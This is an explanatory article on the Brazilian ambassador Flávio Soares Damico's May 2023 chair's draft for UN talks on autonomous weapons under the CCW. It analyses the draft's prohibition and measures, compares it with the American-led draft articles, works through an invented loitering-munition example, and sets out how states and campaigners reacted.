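# Flávio Soares Damico's 2023 chair's draft on autonomous weapons

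## The Geneva talks and Damico's task as chair

In May 2023 Flávio Soares Damico, a Brazilian ambassador chairing United Nations talks in Geneva, put forward a draft report on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The draft combined a rule against deploying or using such weapons where nobody can anticipate and control their effects with a list of measures on how states should build and operate them. It is titled *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) and attributed to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, because the chair writes in the Group's name the report that he hopes it will adopt. The Group did not adopt Damico's draft. Moyes (2023) reported in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* that the session closed in the early hours of 20 May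 with agreement on a much shorter text.

After the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that effective rules would need more detail than the Group had agreed. It added that some of this detail could come from proposals by states, a few of which Damico had included in his draft. The negotiating text now before the Group again combines prohibitions with regulation, which ICRC (2026) calls a two-level approach.

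### The treaty and the consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1983. The main treaty provides a framework, and separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States discussed autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 and then, from 2014, under the CCW. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work. Every state party to the CCW may take part, and the ICRC, universities and campaign groups usually attend. The Group cannot make law, but it sends a report with recommendations to the annual meeting of the treaty's members.

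The Group adopts that report by consensus, so a single objecting state can block any sentence in it. Minor (2023) argued in *Laws for LAWS* that Russia in particular had turned this practice into "an effective veto". In 2021 the Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could not get a substantive report adopted and had to issue his text as a summary under his sole responsibility. Boulanin attributed much of that failure to opposition from Russia and a few other states, especially India and Cuba, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

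Most of the argument in the Group concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules come up constantly. Distinction requires an attacker to aim at combatants and military objects, never at civilians, so a soldier may fire on an enemy gun crew but not on the farmer in the next field. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, as when a commander would have to flatten an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry on its roof. Precautions in attack are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as bombing an arms factory at night, after the workers have gone home.

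An autonomous weapon makes all three harder to apply, because the person who activates it has to judge in advance and may not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when. Minor's example of the harm this can cause is the anti-personnel landmine, which reacts to a wide range of targets for an indefinite time and so goes on harming civilians long after soldiers have laid it. Militaries that use automated missile defences reduce the danger by limiting the time and area of operation. Much of the later drafting in Geneva extends these limits to newer weapons.

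### The two-tier approach

Bruun (2024) points out in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that weapons treaties often combine bans with restrictions, as three of the CCW's five protocols do. A two-tier approach to autonomous weapons would prohibit some types and uses and put limits and requirements on all the rest.

An early version of the two-tier approach came to the Group in France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). The two governments wanted states to renounce lethal weapons operating "completely outside human chain of command and control", and to accept conditions on other lethal weapons with autonomous features. Pecsteen used the idea in his own paper that year, dividing autonomous weapons into "fully" and "partially" autonomous ones. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts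 to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of the 2021 talks, several delegations doubted that regulators could sort weapons by their level of autonomy. The plan had its name by 2022, when Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden asked the Group in their *Working paper* (2022) to "seek consensus on a two-tier approach".

By early 2023 the plan had wide backing. Minor lists the European sponsors, a cross-regional group of 23 states and the Non-Aligned Movement among its supporters, and notes that China had also suggested prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. In October 2022 Austria read a statement to the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states, noting convergence on prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulating the others. The United States and its partners opposed a treaty, but their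 position was closer to the plan than that might suggest. American diplomats accepted that their list of good practices could coexist with a two-tier approach, though they held that "form should follow function" and that it was too early to discuss binding law. India, Israel and Russia were further from supporting the plan.

States agreed more easily on the label than on what to ban. Moyes and Sohrabi (2023), in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, written for the campaign organisation Article 36, called the European version of the prohibition "fantastical". Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, explained the objection, arguing that someone in a chain of command always builds and launches a weapon, so a ban on weapons entirely outside human control would cover nothing, except perhaps machines that other machines had built and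 deployed. This seems right as a reading of the wording, and it helps to explain why governments developing autonomous weapons could support the ban while giving up so little.

States also disagreed about legal form. Using a monitor of state positions, Minor counts 86 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, 11 against and 36 without a clear position. That would be a comfortable majority in most forums, but it did not settle the question in the Group.

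### Damico as chair

Damico was Brazil's special representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing disarmament forum in Geneva. The CCW's members made him chair on 11 February 2022 through a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects. Russia invaded Ukraine later that month. When the Group met on 7 March, the Russian delegation called for a postponement, complaining among other things that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days later delegations were still arguing about whether they could meet. Damico then turned the rest of the session into an informal meeting, to which the normal rules of procedure did not apply. Delegations then began to discuss the written proposals.

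In July 2022, Damico tabled a draft report with language on limits to the design and use of autonomous weapons, and on the human control or judgement that international humanitarian law requires. Many delegations welcomed the effort. Russia, Cuba and to some extent India criticised most of the draft, and by the end of the week the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had removed most of the original language. Its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) retained only a catalogue of the options states had proposed, a reminder that states are responsible for their wrongful acts whatever weapon they use, and a recommendation to "intensify" the work in 2023.

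The members' meeting of November 2022 accepted that recommendation and kept Damico in the chair. It asked the Group to "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of existing CCW protocols. The Group was given ten days of formal sessions in two blocks, 6–10 March and 15–19 May 2023, and Damico added informal meetings on 20 February, 20 April and 2 May.

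A chair in this position writes down what he thinks no delegation will block, which may differ from what his own government wants, as it did in Damico's case. Brazil had joined Austria, Chile, Mexico and others in 2021 in arguing that IHL calls for value judgements that states cannot hand to machines, and it had pressed for regulation that recognises "the centrality of human control". Brazil (2025) later reaffirmed its commitment to a legally binding instrument. The 2023 chair's draft does not call for a treaty or use the phrase "human control".

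### The proposals on the table

At the February meeting, Damico explained how he planned to run the first session. Varella (2023), in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*, writes that it would have three rounds, in which states would present their proposals, compare them with one another in a "horizontal discussion", and then take up common themes. Many delegations asked for a search for common ground, and Uruguay hoped for more than a procedural report. Even Russia called for bridge-building and compromise, which Varella found hard to reconcile with its conduct the year before.

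Ten proposals from 2022 were still under consideration. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists six new or revised working papers for 2023, which differ in type as well as content.

| Sponsors | Kind of paper | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Working paper favouring new law | Prohibit weapons that humans cannot sufficiently control, set positive obligations for the rest, and leave room for a ban on anti-personnel systems |
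| Palestine | Detailed two-tier framework favouring new law | Prohibitions and regulations, with a ban on systems that target people directly |
| Pakistan | Proposal for an international legal instrument | Prohibitions and regulations on development, deployment and use |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Poland joined a later revision) | Draft articles based on existing IHL | Prohibitions and controls that follow IHL principles, with no commitment to new binding rules |
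| Russia | Statement of concepts for its own armed forces | Some controls on weapons with AI, with each state setting its own standards |
| Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay | Draft treaty text | A new Protocol VI to the CCW |

The last of these, the 14-state Protocol VI text, is dated 10 May 2023, so delegations did not have it in March. Eleven of its sponsors had submitted an earlier version in 2022.

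The papers differed widely on legal status but much less on practical limits. The 23 states in 2022, the American-led group and Russia had all accepted, in one form or another, that users might need to restrict the types of targets a weapon engages and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits were a natural starting point for a chair seeking text that could be adopted under the consensus rule.

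### The March session

The session of 6–10 March went better than either session the previous year. Stop Killer Robots' *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* credits Damico's "effective Chairmanship" and records that no state disrupted the substantive debate. In his *Closing Remarks of the Chair* (2023), Damico counted the speakers on each topic: 57 on the characterisation of autonomous weapons (the Group's word for a working description short of a legal definition), 44 on IHL and possible prohibitions and regulations, 29 on human control and ethics, 20 on responsibility, 39 on legal reviews, and 22 on reducing risks and building confidence. He attributed the fall in numbers over the week partly to exhaustion.

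Damico thought an agreed definition was still out of reach, though he saw the idea of systems, other than ordnance, that can engage targets without human intervention as a candidate for further work. He expected to find consensus language on responsibility that year. Some delegations saw legal reviews, the checks a state makes on whether a new weapon would be lawful, as "low-hanging fruit". Everyone endorsed them, but states had not agreed whether each should conduct its own as it saw fit or follow international standards. Damico suggested that they start by sharing good practice voluntarily.

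Many delegations supported the two-tier approach, Damico said, but "we are compelled to face the hard truth" that others did not. They feared that a ban would stigmatise emerging technology, and they saw no clear technical basis for one. He therefore suggested that states promise not to develop or use systems whose operations humans cannot control or supervise, instead of trying to prohibit a category of machine by its characteristics. For permitted weapons, they would make further commitments on targets, duration, area and scale, and on the ability to step in and switch the system off. This would keep much of the substance of the two tiers but apply the rule to the conduct of states rather than to a type of weapon, which sceptics might find easier to accept.

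Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) quotes Damico as saying that human control, human judgement or human-machine interaction, whichever term a delegation preferred, served to secure compliance with the law, keep humans responsible and keep the weapon within a chain of command. He added that views might differ on how to describe its quality and extent, and they differed considerably. Israel argued that week that IHL contains no obligation of human control and does not prescribe how states should comply with its rules. Palestine answered that IHL lacks requirements such as predictability and traceability only because its drafters never had to deal with autonomous machines. Russia would accept a prohibition only where clear evidence showed that a weapon could never be used lawfully. It doubted that such a case would arise, since many existing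 weapons already had a high degree of autonomy.

Observers left with low expectations for May. Russia, India and Israel had warned that they would not negotiate a legal instrument. Moyes and Sohrabi noticed that several states quietly said, near the end, that their positions had not changed. They predicted that the next session would turn into a "blame game".

Damico was more hopeful, at least in public. He told the delegates that the March session would lay the groundwork for May, and promised to "harvest the interventions and the proposals" for measures that could eventually achieve consensus. Some delegations worried that his informal meetings might replace the Group's formal work. He acknowledged the concern but went ahead with the meetings, and planned to circulate preliminary sections of the report before the April meeting so that states could test them. He said he had learned from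 past mistakes and hoped not to repeat them. The full draft is dated 6 May, four days after the last informal meeting and nine days before the Group reconvened.

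## What the draft said, paragraph by paragraph

The earliest public version of the draft is dated 6 May. Damico had promised delegations some preliminary sections before the April meeting, but UNODA's list of documents for the session does not include them, and the conference paper numbered just before the draft is only a compilation of definitions. Outsiders cannot tell which phrases he tried and dropped that spring. The UN's filename gives the date as 12 May, but the contents fit 6 May, because the annex of working papers omits the 14-state Protocol VI text of 10 May. Sri Lanka (2023) used the same paragraph numbers and phrases when it commented on the draft on 15 May, so delegations were evidently working from this text or one very close to it.

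Damico wrote the draft as a finished report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. Its last paragraph already records that the Group adopted it on 19 May, "as orally amended". The first 16 paragraphs deal with procedure and the mandate. In paragraph 17 he introduced what follows as "elements for possible measures and other options", and the Group cannot make law, so a "must" in the later paragraphs either restates a duty that states already have under IHL or records a political commitment.

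### Which weapons the draft covered

Paragraph 18 starts from a long-settled point in the Group, that IHL applies to all weapons whatever technology they use. Damico drew from this a "technology-neutral approach", which focuses on the function a technology performs. A missile that picks out ships with a simple heat sensor would come under the same rules as one that uses a neural network, if both do the same job. Such rules should also last longer, because engineers can change the technology without changing the function.

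Under paragraph 19, the measures should address weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets, without further human intervention". This is looser than a legal definition, but it settles whether some weapons are covered. A weapon does not have to be lethal, although the UN's full name for the subject includes the word "lethal". Damico also dropped the exception for ordnance that he had mentioned in March, so the paragraph covers a munition that finds its own target.

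Other cases are less clear. Because "and" joins the four verbs, a government might argue that a weapon that never tracks anything, such as a mine, is out of scope. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has since dropped "track". Sri Lanka saw a gap in "without further human intervention", since a token human action might also take a weapon out of scope. Damico did not explain why the paragraph keeps the qualifier "based on emerging technologies", which fits poorly with a technology-neutral approach.

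### The prohibition and the measures

The first sentence of paragraph 20 requires states to follow IHL, including distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, when they develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons. The second prohibits states from deploying or using these weapons "if their effects in attacks cannot be anticipated and controlled", as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use.

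That last qualification ties the ban to a place and time, so a commander might lawfully use a weapon over open sea but not near a town. It also leaves the strictness of the test to IHL, and states disagree about how much IHL requires. Paragraph 20 would restrict a government that thinks IHL already requires detailed foresight, but Israel, which had argued in March that IHL contains no obligation of human control, could accept it without changing anything.

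The prohibition is narrower than the commitment Damico had suggested in March. It no longer covers development, as Sri Lanka pointed out. The test also now concerns the system's effects in attacks rather than its operations. A weapon could take an unpredictable route to its target and still pass, as long as the commander can foresee what it will hit and what damage it will do.

Under paragraph 21, the development and deployment of an autonomous weapon "must include possible measures, where appropriate" in its design and use. Damico listed four:

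- (a) limits or other influences on the types of target that the system can engage;
- (b) similar limits on how long it operates, over what area and on what scale, including mechanisms that make it destroy, switch off or disarm itself;
- (c) clear procedures for trained human operators to switch functions on or off, where IHL makes this necessary;
- (d) assessments of its expected performance and reviews of its planned use, to ensure that it is "sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable".

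Damico did not define the qualities in (d). As these words are ordinarily used, a commander can foresee what a predictable system will do and count on a reliable one to do it every time. Operators can grasp how an understandable or explainable system reaches its results, and investigators can reconstruct what a traceable one did.

Paragraph 20 contains the ban and paragraph 21 the regulation. Unlike the second tier of the European proposals, paragraph 21 applies to every weapon within the characterisation, not just those outside the ban. Its stated purpose includes enabling effects to be "anticipated and controlled", which is the test in paragraph 20. A state would therefore apply the measures in paragraph 21, such as limiting the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter flight, and could then use it only if it could anticipate and control the effects in the place where it intends to fight.

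Damico never called this a two-tier approach. In *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*, delivered in May, the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch (2023), asked him to give the two-tier approach an "explicit reference". A weapon that nobody can make predictable under (d) would usually fail paragraph 20 as well, but the text does not make that automatic.

Paragraph 21 gives each state a lot of discretion. The state itself judges where a measure is appropriate. Subparagraphs (a) and (b) use the verbs "control, limit, or otherwise affect", and a designer can affect the choice of targets without restricting it much. Subparagraph (d) sets no threshold for "sufficiently". The paragraph still has some force, because a state that had taken no measures would have to explain why none was appropriate, but the draft names no one to receive that explanation.

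### The human role

Paragraph 22, a single sentence, requires the interaction between humans and machines in the use of autonomous weapons to be consistent with international law, IHL in particular. It does not specify how much interaction the law calls for or at what stage. Paragraph 23 is more concrete. It requires that those responsible for using a weapon be able, "where feasible", to interrupt, disable or otherwise control it, as necessary to comply with IHL. In the law of armed conflict, "feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. An air force could therefore argue that it was not feasible to keep a radio link to a drone under heavy jamming.

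The draft contains no general requirement of human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) describes it as having "prohibitions centred on human control", which is a fair, if generous, reading of paragraph 20, since someone has to do the anticipating and controlling. The Group had agreed in 2019 that "human judgement is essential" if states are to use these weapons lawfully, but Damico did not repeat the sentence. Paragraph 24 also drops the word "human" from "responsible chain of human command and control", a phrase in the guiding principles that the Group had affirmed earlier. The older conclusions still stood, since Damico presented his text as building on the Group's previous work. He was probably avoiding the quarrel over whether to speak of control or judgement.

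The draft also does not ban weapons that target people. Paragraph 21(a) covers "types of targets" in general, so a state could comply by limiting a weapon to enemy infantry. Austria, Palestine and the ICRC had pressed for something stricter.

### Accountability, legal review and risk

From paragraph 24 onwards, "should" largely replaces "must". States should ensure accountability by operating the weapons within a chain of command, designing them so that investigators can attribute responsibility to individuals and states, and training users. The training should cover the types of target the weapon can engage and the circumstances that trigger force. States should also have laws for assessing individual responsibility and mechanisms for reporting and investigating incidents that may have violated IHL. The Group was firmer in its 2017 report, which said that states "must ensure accountability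 for lethal action" by their weapons. Damico may have chosen "should" because his sentence also lists specific methods, which governments like to choose for themselves.

Paragraph 25 mixes stronger and weaker verbs. Legal reviews "must seek to assess" whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and should consider factors such as its technical performance, intended use and possible targets. "Seek to" means that a review need only attempt this assessment. The test is also easy to meet, because a weapon passes if a commander could use it lawfully in one setting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the existing treaty rule on reviews, requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Sri Lanka (2023) asked for those words on 17 May. Damico had also said in March that states needed to discuss when a changed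 system requires a new review, but the draft does not address this. It does keep his proposal that states share good practice voluntarily, adding that such exchanges "could enhance" reviews.

Paragraphs 26 to 28 deal with risk assessment. States should aim for systems predictable and reliable enough that users understand the likely consequences and can avoid unintended attacks. The remedies include the same limits on targets, duration, area and scale as in paragraph 21, along with measures against automation bias (operators' tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement) and unintended bias in the AI itself. Assessments should run from design through to deployment and take account of civilian casualties. They "could" include ethics reviews, which is the draft's only mention of ethics.

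### The proposed mandate

In paragraph 30 Damico recommended that the Group go beyond elaborating possible measures and "develop, by consensus, a single set of measures", again taking into account the example of the CCW's protocols and "other options". Delegations would have had to merge their rival papers into one text, a real step for a group that had spent the previous two years comparing them.

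The recommendation left open what kind of text would result. A protocol is legally binding, while "other options" could mean a political declaration or a list of good practices, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the phrase. The draft set no deadline for finishing, left the number of meeting days in 2024 blank in square brackets, and kept the consensus rule.

### The wording shared with the American-led proposal

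Much of this language can be traced to *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States sponsored together with Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The 13 March revision contains the central phrase of paragraphs 20 and 21 and most of the list of measures. Damico's annex names this revision among the working papers.

| Chair's draft | American-led draft articles | How they compare |
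|---|---|---|
| 20: no deployment or use if effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" | Article 1(2): states may develop only systems whose effects are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" | Same test, moved from development to deployment and use |
| 21(a): types of target | Article 1(2)(c)(i) | Identical wording |
| 21(b): duration, area and scale | Article 1(2)(c)(ii) | Identical until the list of self-destruct and similar mechanisms, which differs slightly |
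| 21(c): procedures for trained operators | Article 1(2)(c)(v) | Both have "enhance control or improve decision-making over the use of force"; the procedures are new |
| 21(d): predictability and related qualities | Article 1(2)(a) | Both assess performance in the "anticipated circumstances of its use"; the list of qualities is new |
| 24: accountability | Article 6 | Chain of command, training and incident reporting in both; design for attribution is new |
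| 27: bias and unintended engagements | Article 1(2)(c)(i)–(iv) | Nearly identical list of measures |

Two of the four measures in paragraph 21 come almost word for word from the American-led text, a third borrows its closing phrase, and only (d) is mostly independent of it. The choice made sense for a chair who needed consensus, because American diplomats would have found it awkward to reject phrases they had sponsored. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes a US preference for statements that apply existing law to these weapons. In a later submission under General Assembly resolution 78/241, the United States maintained that IHL "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations".

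Damico strengthened the language he borrowed from the American-led draft articles. In those articles, measures during development "should include" the "consideration of potential precautions", so a state would satisfy them by considering limits on targets or duration. In paragraph 21 of Damico's draft, the weapon's development and deployment "must include" such measures, where appropriate. Article 7 of the draft articles provides that they create no legal obligation, but Damico included no such disclaimer. His paragraph 23, on the ability to interrupt a weapon, also goes further than the draft articles, which list monitoring among the precautions that commanders may find feasible.

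In other places the six governments had asked for more than he did. Article 1 of their American-led text would forbid designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to conduct engagements for which no commander or operator would be responsible. The chair's draft has no prohibition on design. It also omits the detailed articles on how a commander should weigh proportionality, with factors such as the presence of civilians in the area and the performance of the autonomous functions. On the development of weapons, the American-led text is therefore more ambitious than the chair's draft.

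### An invented example: a munition that hunts radars

Suppose an air force has a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its sensor recognises the signals of three models of enemy air-defence radar, and nobody approves the individual strike. Before launch, the operator limits it to an area of 20 by 20 kilometres and a flight time of 90 minutes, after which it disarms itself and lands.

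The munition falls within paragraph 19 because, after launch, it identifies, selects, tracks and attacks a radar without further human involvement. Under paragraph 18, it does not matter whether the recognition software uses a list of frequencies or a neural network. The draft would not apply if an operator had to confirm each dive.

Under paragraph 20, whether the air force may use the munition depends on the area in which it is set to operate. Over a desert where the only emitters are military, the commander can anticipate that the munition will destroy one of three types of radar or nothing, and the limits on area and time keep those effects under control. If the enemy parks its radars beside blocks of flats, the commander cannot know which of them will be switched on or who will be nearby when the munition dives. The air force must not use it there unless tighter settings solve the problem.

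The target list addresses paragraph 21(a), and the box, the clock and the self-disarming mechanism address 21(b). For 21(c), the air force would write a procedure for arming and recalling the munition. For 21(d), it would test the sensor against both civilian and military signals, log what the munition detected and review each planned mission. Paragraph 22 would add no requirement that an engineer could measure. Paragraph 23 requires that the operator be able to call off the attack where feasible, so losing the link to jamming could be permissible. The designers could make the munition abort whenever it loses contact, but the draft does not require this.

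On accountability, the draft would have the air force place the mission under a named commander, train operators in what triggers the munition, and investigate if it hits an airport's weather radar. The munition would easily pass the legal review, since the desert mission shows that it can be used lawfully. The risk assessment should consider false matches and operators who trust the sensor too much.

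With different software, the munition could learn new targets in flight. Enemy crews often switch their radars off to hide, but a certain kind of truck travels with them, and farmers in the area drive the same kind. The munition could detect that the trucks travel with the crews, add the truck to its target list and attack the next one it detects.

The munition is still within paragraphs 18 and 19, since its function has not changed. Under paragraph 20, the commander still knows where and when it may strike but no longer knows what it may strike. Over farmland, it is hard to see how anyone could anticipate the effects well enough to satisfy distinction, so the air force could not use it there. Over a stretch of desert with no civilians, a government could argue that anything the munition learned to attack would be military, so its effects were foreseeable enough. The draft would not ban all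 weapons that learn. The ICRC takes a stricter view in *Autonomous weapons* (2023), which says states should prohibit unpredictable weapons, including those that "learn" targets during use.

The measures in paragraph 21 would also become harder to satisfy. Under (a), the obvious step is to lock the target list, or to let the munition refine its recognition of the three radars but not add other targets. The air force could reply that locking the list is not appropriate, because learning is the point of the upgrade. Compliance would then depend mainly on the limits on time and area under (b). A procedure under (c) might let the operator switch learning off. Measure (d) would be the hardest to satisfy, because no test before launch can show how the munition will treat a target it has not yet learned, and a log would help only the investigators.

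The same problem affects later paragraphs. The recall link in paragraph 23 matters more than before and is no easier to keep open. Paragraph 24(c) recommends teaching operators which types of target the munition engages, but instructors cannot do this because nobody has the full list. A legal review could still find that the munition could be used lawfully over empty desert, and the draft does not settle whether a target learned in flight requires a new review. Paragraphs 26 and 27 adequately describe the danger to the farmers as a risk of unintended engagement, but recommend only that states consider it.

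Article 1(2) of the American-led draft articles applies to development, so the six governments would have to ask, while the learning munition was still being designed, whether its effects could ever be anticipated and controlled as distinction and proportionality require. Under the chair's draft, a state could build and test the munition with whatever measures it judged appropriate, and the prohibition would apply only at deployment.

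## How states and campaigners judged the draft

On 15 May, the first day of the session, 52 states endorsed the draft as a starting point. Their joint statement, Germany and the Philippines' *Translating the Progress at the GGE LAWS into a Substantive Outcome* (2023), called it "a very good basis for discussion". Other governments and the campaign groups thought the draft should require more of states. Russia saw no need for new rules, and a few governments had doubts that are harder to define.

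### A good basis

The signatories included all 27 members of the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Ukraine and nine Latin American countries. None came from Africa or the Arab world. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and Türkiye did not sign.

All seven sponsors of the American-led draft articles, who wanted no new binding law, signed the statement. So did ten of the 14 states that UNODA lists as sponsors of the draft Protocol VI, a treaty they had just proposed. The other four, El Salvador, Nigeria, Palestine and Sierra Leone, did not sign. Both groups could sign because the statement leaves out the question of legal form, so a signature is poor evidence of support for a treaty. The statement does not use the terms "legally binding" or "two-tier". The 52 signatories said only that they shared an approach that combined prohibitions with "measures and regulations"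 and centred on compliance with international law.

The 52 signatories saw "some crucial elements" of this approach in the draft. They welcomed its attention to the role of humans, responsibility, legal reviews and risk mitigation. They also credited it with ensuring human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, which overstated its scope, since paragraph 22 deals with human-machine interaction only when the weapon is in use. Delegations variously spoke of control, judgement or involvement, but they broadly agreed that "humans must remain at the center", and the signatories asked everyone to focus on the substance rather than the terms.

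They wanted the Group to do more work on limits and controls, weapons reviews, risk mitigation and unintended bias. They also asked for more on understandability and explainability, two of the qualities in paragraph 21(d), and said that ethical perspectives should guide the framework.

The argument for accepting such a modest text rested mostly on the consensus rule. The Dutch ambassador, In den Bosch, said that the Netherlands supported a legally binding document but understood that some members were not ready for one. He backed Damico's proposal that the Group develop a single set of measures. He asked each delegation to "go as far as you can", and hoped that the more ambitious would come along "for at least as far as the journey will take us this year". He also wanted the report to name human judgement and control explicitly. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) took a similar position in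 *EU Lines to Take*. It had the impression that the two-tier approach had gained support in Damico's informal meetings, and thought it "merits inclusion in the final report".

The Group's recent record supported this reasoning. After the meagre results of 2021 and 2022, a text with a characterisation, a prohibition and a list of measures would have been a clear advance, and later negotiators could have tried to make it binding. The weakness was that the signatories wanted different outcomes. The American-led group probably wanted little more than the draft, which was largely in its own words, while Uruguay and the Philippines saw it as a step towards a treaty.

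### Too weak

Sri Lanka also began politely, calling the draft "a good basis to commence our work" in its 15 May statement, *Second Session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). It then asked for changes that would have made the draft much stricter.

It objected that paragraph 20 refers to IHL as the only applicable law, which it considered a setback after years in which many delegations had raised ethics and human dignity. It said human rights law and the UN Charter were also relevant. The restriction to IHL matters most for weapons that target people. IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, so the rule of distinction gives no reason to ban a machine that picks out infantry and shoots them. Anyone who wants that ban has to argue from the dignity of the person targeted or from some other ethical ground, and the draft contained little to support such an argument.

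Sri Lanka also wanted the prohibition to cover development, as, more surprisingly, did the sponsors of the American-led draft articles. A government might object that engineers often learn only from late testing whether they can control a system. The American wording meets this objection reasonably well because its test is whether the effects are capable of being controlled.

The most consequential request was to move the qualities in paragraph 21(d) from the list of measures into the ban in paragraph 20. Sri Lanka wanted to prohibit weapons that were not predictable, reliable, explainable and understandable, because it said they cannot comply with IHL. Under its version, a radar-hunting munition would be unlawful even over empty desert if nobody could explain how it chose new targets. With development added to the ban, an air force could not build such a munition either.

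Sri Lanka was responding to unnamed delegations that considered these requirements new regulations beyond what IHL demands. Their objection has some force. Under IHL, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker aims at, the civilian harm he expects and the precautions he takes. He does not have to explain how his weapon works. If trials showed that a sensor picked out the right radar 999 times in 1,000, a commander could use it with due regard for civilians even if its engineers could not say which features of the signal it relied on. A rule forbidding the sensor because it is unexplainable would therefore be new.

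Sri Lanka replied that the requirements would ensure that IHL "is progressively developed to respond to evolving military technologies". It said the requirements would also make the law clearer, because states had designed IHL for weapons under human control. Palestine had made a similar argument in March.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Sri Lanka's other claim, that weapons without these qualities cannot comply with IHL. If that is true, the law already requires them, and no progressive development is needed. The claim is convincing for predictability and reliability, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate. It is weaker for explainability, as the sensor shows. Traceability, which Sri Lanka left out of its list of banned defects, mainly helps investigators after an attack, and a strike can be lawful without it. For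 explainability and traceability, Sri Lanka needed the argument for new law, which its opponents refused to accept.

According to the ICRC, most delegations backed the requirement that systems be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. On 17 May, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland, all among the 52, held a lunchtime event on unpredictability with a women's peace organisation.

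That same day Sri Lanka argued that states should not accept a weaker duty of legal review for autonomous weapons than Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already imposes. It recalled that most provisions of the Additional Protocols had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. This was a way to apply the duty to the United States, India and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, though governments disagree about whether Article 36 itself is customary. Sri Lanka supported a Swiss and Irish suggestion to delete "seek to" from paragraph 25. It wanted reviewers to consider malfunctions, cyberattacks and programming errors, to ask whether a weapon violates the target's right to life or dignity, and to repeat the review throughout the weapon's life.

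It also admitted that such reviews would need technical, medical, legal and operational experts, and would have to be more frequent as weapons grew more sophisticated. Many governments would struggle to pay for that. The admission makes Damico's phrase "taking into account existing capacities and capabilities" look less like a loophole.

The sponsors of Protocol VI had proposed a complete alternative. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, describe the 2022 version as seven articles: general provisions, characterisation, prohibitions and regulations, weapons review, risk mitigation, compliance, and consultations. The headings overlap a good deal with those of the chair's draft. The two texts differ mainly in what would happen after adoption. Under Protocol VI, parties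 would have to deal with violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction or control. They would also meet every year. Before each meeting, they would send the treaty's support unit a report on their compliance, which the unit would circulate to the other parties, so even a government that had placed no limits on a weapon would have to account for itself to the others.

The protocol is also stricter about human control. The Philippine News Agency reported that it would require states to retain "meaningful human control" over the entire life cycle of any autonomous weapon it still allowed. Evan Garcia, then the Philippine ambassador in Geneva, said the aim was to stop machines from making life-or-death decisions and "reducing humans to mere data sets". The chair's draft does not ban all fully autonomous weapons or all autonomous anti-personnel weapons. Ten of the 2023 sponsors,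 including Palestine, had earlier argued for a protocol banning both, as Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) records.

The draft lacked the legal force and the ban on development that the papers from Palestine and Pakistan proposed. The ICRC wanted tighter limits that would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and allow attacks only where no civilians are present.

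Stop Killer Robots judged that the draft fell short of legal rules but contained "useful policy elements", among them its characterisation of autonomous weapons and its requirement to regulate their development and use. The campaign added that some states outside the group of 52 had called the draft a minimum.

### Too much

Russia's case starts from the premise, which paragraph 18 of the draft accepts, that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon whatever its technology. If so, a weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target is already illegal to use. On 1 November 2023, a delegate at the UN General Assembly took a position that matches Russia's. According to the UN record, the delegate said that international law fully applies to these weapons and "does not need to be updated", opposed any legally binding instrument, and objected to an "undue focus" on human rights and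 ethics. The delegate also said that the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience could not be the sole basis for restricting a type of weapon.

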